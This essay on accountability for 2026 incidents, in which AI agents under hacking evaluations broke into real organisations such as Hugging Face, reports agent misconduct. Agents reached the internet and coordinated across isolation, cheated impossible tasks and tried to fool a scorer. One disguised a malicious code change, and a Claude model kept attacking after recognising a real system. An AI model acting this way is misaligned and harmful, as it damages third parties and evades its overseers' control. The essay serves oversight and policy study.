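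OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and told the software's maker about the flaw. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face.

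Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, after another alert, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. It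 told Hugging Face that day, a week after the breach had ended, and the public on 21 July.

Many other people also contributed to what happened. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' software, used login details that strangers had left in public, and used a system that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open. Modal's technical chief told Reuters that Modal's own platform was not compromised (quoted on Willison's blog, 2026).

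Even so, the problem of many hands is not hard to resolve here, because OpenAI switched off the safeguards, launched the agents, received the alerts and restarted the tests. Thompson's advice to describe a failure narrowly works well in this case, since somebody advised on 27 June that the run could continue, and somebody approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI gives these people's roles but not their names.

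Legal blame is harder to assign. The main American law against hacking punishes intentional access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. In a negligence lawsuit, Hugging Face wouldn't need to prove intent, but it would have to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care, and its best evidence would be the alerts of June and July.

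### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice. The team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

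OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute?

All seven are about the agents, and OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the compromise went, whether the company had investigated it properly and whether its planned fixes would work. It also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

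The investigators could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access too. That was a sensible precaution so soon after a break-in, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would do the same again, or something worse, in a slightly different situation.

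OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the engagement's scope and terms. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR says that, apart from the cuts it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

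The missing context about the main model could matter. In July OpenAI described an "even more capable" pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it described a research prototype that it had never intended to release. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a prototype can still influence products, for example by generating their training data. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not let METR look into that.

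Within these limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the benchmark's targets have this problem. The agents looked for a way to cheat instead, and many joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task.

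METR also corrected a July report in Fortune (2026) that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, so they put enormous effort into fooling it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

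The extra visits improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196. To test coverage, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript each came from. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board.

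Three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to favor the attackers. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as something harmless, and the model's summary didn't make the deception clear. The investigators had a second copy of the model check the first, and its response suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. METR found no specific case of the model lying to it, but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

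The investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but it was not meant to judge OpenAI's conduct. The public account of that conduct is OpenAI's own report, which METR did not see before publication and did not check. In it, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they reached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the outside testers who attacked the monitoring in October still found new vulnerabilities.

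METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter wouldn't have had to worry about this.

### The tests with Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found six runs in which a Claude model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic tried to notify all three on 27 July but at first reached only two, neither of which had noticed anything.

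All six runs used a test environment belonging to Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. In the most serious incident, Irregular's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data.

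Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says neither organisation knew about the open connection until the July review. It says either could have checked the connections beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly. This is the year's clearest example of how involving a second organisation can leave a safety check that neither carries out. A developer that builds and runs its own test at least knows whose job it is to disconnect the machines, although OpenAI's experience shows that this isn't enough.

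Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in line with the blameless postmortem, a practice in which engineers study a failure without accusing anyone. This is generous to Irregular and should get the problems fixed faster than an argument would. But it doesn't establish whose mistake it was, which the three organisations would need to know if they wanted compensation.

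Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is convincing for the start of each attack, because Claude had false information, but less so for what followed. In all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on anyway. A newer research model stopped when it realised this. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing strong conclusions from three incidents.

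Irregular emphasised how new and complex the field is and said that more capable models need more carefully controlled test environments. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes Irregular as also arguing that such discoveries show the need for rigorous testing. They do, but they also show that the testers themselves need to be tested. Irregular has promised a white paper.

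Models from Meta and Google also entered outside companies' systems during tests. It is unclear who configured those tests or how each party explained the fault.

Anthropic promised METR better terms than OpenAI had given it, with access to all the transcripts and some ability to query the models. Tom's Guide reported in October that METR's investigation was under way.

### A government evaluator's turn

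UK AISI had a similar problem a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. From 25 to 28 July, agents in one of its hacking evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026). The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm. It found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, Cyber Daily reports. Most came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a couple from one on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

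AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out whether people could misuse them. These were the institute's own choices, so nobody can blame this incident on a misunderstanding with a contractor. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the technical report lists these choices among five possible contributing factors, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

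The institute had a good reason to test this way, because a criminal's agent would have internet access too. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach four days before these runs began, which gave the institute fresh reason to set explicit limits for its agents and watch them closely. Its staff responded well once they noticed the problem on 28 July. They began investigating within an hour, stopped the tests and published an account on 4 August.

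The institute investigated itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic did at first. It is part of a government department, so Parliament can at least question ministers about it. No comparable body can routinely summon a private developer's managers.

### Who has to warn the victim?

California's reporting duty under SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody. The law also exempts what a model does during an evaluation, as Goyal and colleagues note. That exemption makes sense when a tester is trying to provoke a model into misbehaving in a sealed environment, but very little sense once the model is inside another company's systems.

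Ordinary data-breach laws don't fill this gap well, because they generally require the organisation that held the data to notify people, and that organisation may not know that anything has happened. The first two organisations Anthropic reached might never have found out if it hadn't searched its own records and chosen to contact them.

Goyal and colleagues cite a breach of Australian government websites by OpenAI agents. The breach involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and notice came months late. People whose records an intruder has seen can't take precautions until somebody tells them. A developer whose agent enters someone else's system should therefore have to notify the owner within days of finding out, even if the agent was taking a test.

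| Incident | Who designed the test | Who configured it | Who noticed | Who told the victim and the authorities, and when | Who investigated | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | ExploitGym's developers | OpenAI | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its agents | OpenAI told Hugging Face a week after the breach ended; Hugging Face had already told law enforcement | Both companies; METR and Redwood, on seven questions | OpenAI shut down the main model and changed its controls; penalty unknown |
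| Claude models at three organisations, from April | Irregular and Anthropic | Irregular and Anthropic; exact division unknown | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic began notifying the victims on 27 July, up to three months late; notice to authorities unknown | Anthropic with Irregular; then METR | Anthropic paused its hacking tests and promised stricter checks on contractors; penalty unknown |
| Meta and Google models at outside companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
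| UK AISI's runs, 25–28 July | UK AISI | UK AISI | UK AISI, 28 July | UK AISI told the public on 4 August; notice to the targets unknown | UK AISI | UK AISI stopped the tests; penalty unknown |
| OpenAI agents and Australian Medicare | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Months late; who gave notice is unknown | An Australian inquiry | Unknown |

### Learning and blame

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents like these, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. AI companies would keep a systematic log of cases in which agents defied their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead each investigation, or at least review it thoroughly. They would establish what happened, trace the behaviour to the training that produced it, and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging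 Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal.

A full investigation of this kind would take much more access than METR got at OpenAI. Investigators would need to run every model involved, recreate the situation, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, somebody would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts quickly. Its six days at OpenAI were one of these narrower investigations. The investigators had the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but they couldn't run the main model, and the origins of its behaviour were out of scope.

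Investigators would have plenty to examine. In the spring, METR's review of four developers documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped test environments, and some had tried to cover their tracks. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that the later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, nine days apart, did not establish an industry pattern. That caution was fair, but only about break-ins at other companies.

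Aviation has a system for investigating accidents. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. They must also preserve the wreckage and recorders. The board can enter the site, test the parts and issue subpoenas. The manufacturer's engineers usually help because they know the aircraft best, but the board directs the work and keeps out lawyers and insurers.

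People may speak more openly to investigators who aren't trying to punish them. American law therefore doesn't allow the board's own reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though courts can still hear the facts its investigators gathered. Regulators and prosecutors make their own inquiries. The 2021 criminal case against Boeing, for example, was separate from the accident investigations.

An AI investigator could work in much the same way, examining the model instead of the wreckage. OpenAI has kept the model involved in the Hugging Face breach in restricted storage, so someone with the authority could still test it. The biggest difference is that an AI agent's break-in may appear only in the developer's logs, whereas everybody notices a plane crash, so a duty to keep those logs and report incidents recorded in them would matter even more than it does in aviation.

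Blameless investigation works in aviation partly because somebody else deals with blame. Anthropic's postmortem and METR's work at OpenAI were useful for learning, but neither was meant to decide whether anyone had been negligent. If no court or regulator takes up that question, then in practice nobody answers for the harm.

Public bodies have begun to investigate. According to Tom's Guide, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. Unlike METR, the commission can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. In the Senate, Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September about the breach and wider patterns in AI agent incidents. The outcomes of these inquiries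 and of the Australian one are not yet known.
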